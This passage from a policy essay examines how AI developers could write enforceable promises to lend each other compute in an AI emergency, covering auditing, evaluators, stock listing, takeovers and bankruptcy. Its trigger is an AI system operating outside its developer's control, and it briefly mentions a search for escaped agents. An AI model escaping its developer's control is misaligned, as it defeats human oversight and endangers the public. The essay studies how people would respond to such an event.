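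As with an advance commitment on compute, the company signs while the trigger still looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the company benefits immediately through public goodwill, better employee relations and a lower risk of hostile regulation.

Directors have to act in the interests of the corporation and its shareholders, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this doesn't prevent them from promising away its profits as the proposal requires. They say American courts defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith, and that this deference covers corporate giving. In 1953 a New Jersey court upheld a manufacturer's $1,500 gift to Princeton University. In 1991 Delaware's highest court approved a settlement that let Occidental Petroleum spend tens of millions of dollars on a museum for its chairman's art collection.

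Delaware courts expect corporate gifts to be reasonable, and none of the older cases involved giving away much of a company's income. A museum is tiny next to a trillion-dollar profit, so those cases may not support a commitment to give away a large share of one. But a court should arguably judge the decision as of the time the directors made it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of giving away $200 billion has an expected cost of $200 million, which a large company could plausibly recover in goodwill. This is a good argument, but no court appears to have tested it on a promise of this size.

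Directors could defend the compute promise more easily. If the annual chance of an emergency is 5 percent and keeping the promise would cost Anthropic $2 billion, the expected cost is $100 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of its revenue at the rate of early 2026. Its directors can also cite the company's public purpose. If Developer B makes an equal promise in return, the arrangement looks more like mutual insurance than a gift.

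When two developers promise each other chips, each promise is made in return for the other, which also helps with enforcement. Courts generally won't enforce a promise to give something for nothing, though they make exceptions for some charitable pledges and for people who have relied on a promise. A windfall clause therefore needs either something in return or a carefully chosen legal form.

Even a valid contract may be hard to enforce against a very powerful company. A developer that earns more than 1 percent of world output could litigate for years, move profits to an affiliate that never signed, or persuade a friendly government to intervene. A developer in a declared emergency has less time to prepare such a defence, but it only has to delay for 60 days. This is the main reason to have a third party hold the chips, since B then needs nothing from A after the declaration.

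Anthropic has something that resembles a small windfall clause. It has issued about 847 million shares to a public benefit subsidiary, which will own just under 5 percent of the company after the listing. At the $74 a share that the prospectus assumes, they are worth about $63 billion. Each time the share price rises by another 50 percent, the board may, but need not, add up to 2 percent more. Unlike with most pledges, the shares have been allocated in advance, but Anthropic wholly owns the subsidiary, so the recipient is not independent of the giver.

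### What an auditor would need to know

What an auditor needs to check depends on the promise. If a company promises to lend 10 percent of its compute to a rival, the auditor mainly has to establish the company's total compute, since the rival can measure what it receives. If the company promises to move 10 percent into its own safety research, the auditor also needs to know how the company divides its compute and whether the work it labels as safety research actually is safety research.

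The total is the easiest part to check, because suppliers send invoices and financial auditors already review what a company spends. Outsiders can also make a reasonable guess. Before Anthropic published any accounts, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, or 40 percent on inference. Gan reports from the company's later registration statement that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent. Spending is an imperfect guide to computing capacity, however, because Anthropic pays for several kinds of chip on different terms. An auditor would have to convert the invoices into H100-equivalents.

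In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users accounted for up to 7 percentage points of this, and training, research and internal use for at least 66. It based the estimate on the registration statement that Anthropic had to publish before listing its shares. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split, but it says in a passage quoted by Gan that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

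Running compute as a shared pool makes commercial sense because it leaves fewer chips idle. It also makes the loan to a rival easier to define, because 10 percent of one pool is a clear amount. But no one can tell from the financial accounts how much of the pool went to safety research. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the draft filing gave no figure for safety research spending, and Anthropic acknowledged that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff.

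*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, estimates that safety work took about 6 percent of research compute in one sample week. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the dates as 13 to 20 July. For research that AI systems largely carried out themselves, the share was about 12 percent. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers both figures conservative and warns that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

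If research and development took about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, 6 percent of it is about 4 percent of the company's total, close to the 5 percent Gan assumed for his model developer. The figure is useful, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable, but it isn't good enough to enforce a promise. The labels were best-effort, as Gan notes, and one week is too short to show how much the share normally varies. The week also ended three days before Anthropic began searching its records for escaped agents, so the figure is weak evidence of what the company does in an emergency.

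Small labelling errors can greatly inflate the reported safety share when the true share is low. If safety research takes 6 percent of research compute and staff wrongly label 2 percent of the rest as safety, the reported share rises to almost 8 percent, and nearly a quarter of that is other work. A company could also mislabel work on purpose to meet a target without doing the safety research it requires.

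An auditor could work in four steps:

1. Have staff record each job's purpose before it runs, so that nobody can choose the label after seeing the total.
2. Take the chip-hours for each job from the scheduler's records.
3. Compare the sum with the suppliers' invoices. If suppliers billed for 100 million chip-hours and the recorded jobs add up to 92 million, the company has to account for the other 8 million.
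4. Draw a random sample of safety jobs, weighted by chip-hours, and read the plans, code and results.

If 100 sampled jobs all turn out to be real safety research, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that less than 3 percent of the labelled compute went to other work (0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05). Judging each job is the hard part. Research that Gan cites found that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but a training run might serve safety, capability or both. The transparency rule, which requires companies to publish what they do on safety compute, would spare the auditor many of these judgments.

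Commitments to reassign staff need their own records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a GovAI proposal for tracking how far AI research has been automated, includes a measure of how researchers divide their time. Records of that kind could also show whether 50 engineers had actually moved to safety work or had only changed job titles.

### What embedded evaluators could see

Anthropic has listed compute allocation among the measurements its planned embedded evaluators could monitor. They are to have access to "internal processes, systems, and data comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* adds that such evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. With that access, they could probably watch the compute scheduler during an emergency, interview the researchers who were supposed to receive chips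 and notice within hours if the chips hadn't been reallocated.

Evaluators with the same access as risk assessment teams might not see everything an auditor needs. Those teams don't necessarily handle suppliers' invoices or leases, so the evaluators could measure how the pool of compute is divided but not confirm its size. A contract for emergency compute should name these records explicitly.

The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that the arrangement is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies publish firm terms. A company could withdraw the evaluators' badges if their findings began to hurt its business. Someone auditing a compute promise would need a fixed term and the right to report a shortfall directly to the recipient and the declaring body without the company's approval.

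### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's registration statement became public on 26 October 2026 and is the source of much of what outsiders know about the company's compute. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the filing also revealed a delay in training a powerful model because of security concerns. The duty to inform investors can thus produce facts that senators and journalists failed to get from OpenAI. But that duty covers what investors need to value the company, and safety research at 4 percent of compute may not qualify.

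A company listed on a stock exchange would find it harder to abandon a large compute contract quietly. Listed American companies have four business days to report that they have signed or ended a major contract outside their ordinary business. If a promise of 10 percent of a company's compute counted as major, the public would find out when the company cancelled it. Listed companies also have four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. That is usually too late to help the body that declares the emergency, but it does limit how long a company can conceal one.

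Shareholders can sue a company over misleading statements, such as a claim to have emergency chips ready when it had none. But they would be suing for their losses on the shares, and the lawsuit wouldn't get anyone the chips. Careful wording also protects the company. Anthropic tells investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports. Lawyers reviewing a compute promise for a prospectus would push for similar caveats, so a listing could make public promises more accurate but weaker.

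Investors could also press the company to keep its chips. Anthropic's investors would have little power to force this, since the founders hold most of the votes and directors of a public benefit corporation can put its purpose ahead of profit in a particular case. The founders may also care less about lost sales than ordinary owners would. Mint reports that each founder can sell or give away 98 percent of their shares before losing their say over the special share. This could make it easier for the founders to honour an expensive promise, though they would also lose less if breaking one hurt the share price.

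### A new chief executive

The example clause has no stated legal form. If Developer A adopted it as an internal policy, a new chief executive could ask the board to repeal it. If A signed it as a contract, the new chief executive could still pay the penalty instead of delivering, or send the oldest chips. The wording below deals with all three problems.

> Developer A will lend Developer B's safety researchers 10 percent of A's computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, if the national AI safety institute declares that an AI system is operating outside its developer's control. In return, B makes an equal promise to A. A's cloud provider, which also signs this agreement, will transfer the capacity within 72 hours without waiting for A's approval. The loan ends after 60 days or when the institute declares the emergency over, whichever comes first. A will pay B the market rent for any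 capacity that arrives late because of A. A, B and the institute must all agree to any change. Either developer may leave with three years' notice.

The chief executive can no longer block the transfer, because the cloud provider carries it out. She also can't repeal the promise when an emergency looks likely, unless she foresaw the emergency three years earlier. The payment is now an estimate of B's loss, so a court should enforce it.

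Developer A gives up its judgment about the particular emergency, so even if the institute makes a mistake, A must hand over the chips first and appeal afterwards. A also has to warn some customers that it may interrupt their service, and it can't easily leave the cloud provider that holds the capacity. This last restriction is considerable for a company with several suppliers. If the provider that signs supplies 30 percent of A's compute, it has to give up a third of that. Spreading the loan across all the suppliers would be less disruptive but would require all of them to sign.

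### A takeover

The effect of a takeover on the contract depends on how the buyer structures the deal. In a merger, the surviving company normally inherits A's contracts. If the buyer purchases A's shares, A remains bound, but its new owner could move most of the chips to another subsidiary, so that A's promise to lend 10 percent would cover very few chips. If the buyer purchases only the chips and leases, the promise may stay with A. B could also buy A, which would make the lender and the recipient the same company.

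> The promised amount is 10 percent of A's capacity on the day of the declaration or of its average capacity over the previous year, whichever is larger. A may not sell or transfer more than 5 percent of its capacity unless the new holder takes on a matching share of this promise, and the cloud provider will not carry out a transfer that breaks this rule. If A and B come under common control, the institute takes B's place as recipient.

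Suppose A has 1.7 million H100-equivalents and a new owner moves 80 percent of them elsewhere six months before an emergency. A has 340,000 left and, under the original wording, would owe a tenth of them, or 34,000. With averaging, it would owe a tenth of its average over the year, which is 1.02 million, so it would owe 102,000. The cloud provider's signature matters more than the averaging because it can prevent the capacity from being moved.

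The promise should hardly affect the price of a large developer. An expected cost of $100 million a year, discounted at 10 percent, has a present value of about $1 billion, or 0.05 percent of the $2 trillion valuation that some expected for Anthropic. The loss of flexibility matters more. A would need to find a buyer willing to let a rival's staff use its data centres, and even an ordinary sale of spare capacity could require another signature. A company that expects frequent reorganisations would want a limit above 5 percent, which would leave more room for evasion.

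### A cash shortage during the emergency

An AI emergency could itself cause the shortage. Customers might leave, a government might shut down the affected models, and victims might sue. Anthropic has warned investors that it can't insure against the damages from a catastrophic incident, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by International Business Times. Anthropic would still owe its compute bills. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays a Reuters report that about 80 percent of the $518 billion in an earlier version of the filing was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

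Anthropic has $131 billion in funds, according to thezvi, and Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest compute deals will average $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. On these figures, Anthropic could cover those deals for about 15 months without any revenue, much longer than the loan would last. A smaller developer could run out of money within weeks. If it then stopped paying its cloud provider, the provider could cut off the chips that B was using.

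A's bankruptcy would be worse for B. A bankrupt American company can get court approval to abandon contracts it hasn't finished performing, and lawsuits against it generally stop. B would have to claim damages alongside the other creditors and might recover a fraction of its claim years later. The reserve air fleet lost 13 modified planes in much the same way when Pan Am went bankrupt. The clause therefore needs to be backed by money that A's other creditors can't reach.

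> When A signs, it deposits 60 days' market rent for the promised capacity with an independent trustee, and it tops up the deposit every quarter. If A stops paying the cloud provider during a loan, the trustee pays for the lent capacity and the provider keeps supplying it to B. Any creditor with a claim on A's chips must agree in advance not to interrupt the loan.

By the earlier estimate, the deposit would be about $610 million. It has to be in place from the start, because a bankruptcy court can reverse some payments that a failing company made in its last months. The trustee could hold government bonds. If these earned 4 percent and A could have earned 10 percent by investing in its business, the deposit would cost A about $37 million a year. If A tripled its compute, the deposit would rise to about $1.8 billion at the same rent.

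A would pay this cost every year, whether or not an emergency occurs, so it would probably want some payment for standby duty, as the airlines get. It could also borrow less, since lenders prefer chips that nobody else can claim. The trustee couldn't release the money to save the company, so in a severe crisis A might have to dismiss its own engineers while hundreds of millions of dollars stayed in the trust to supply a competitor's researchers.
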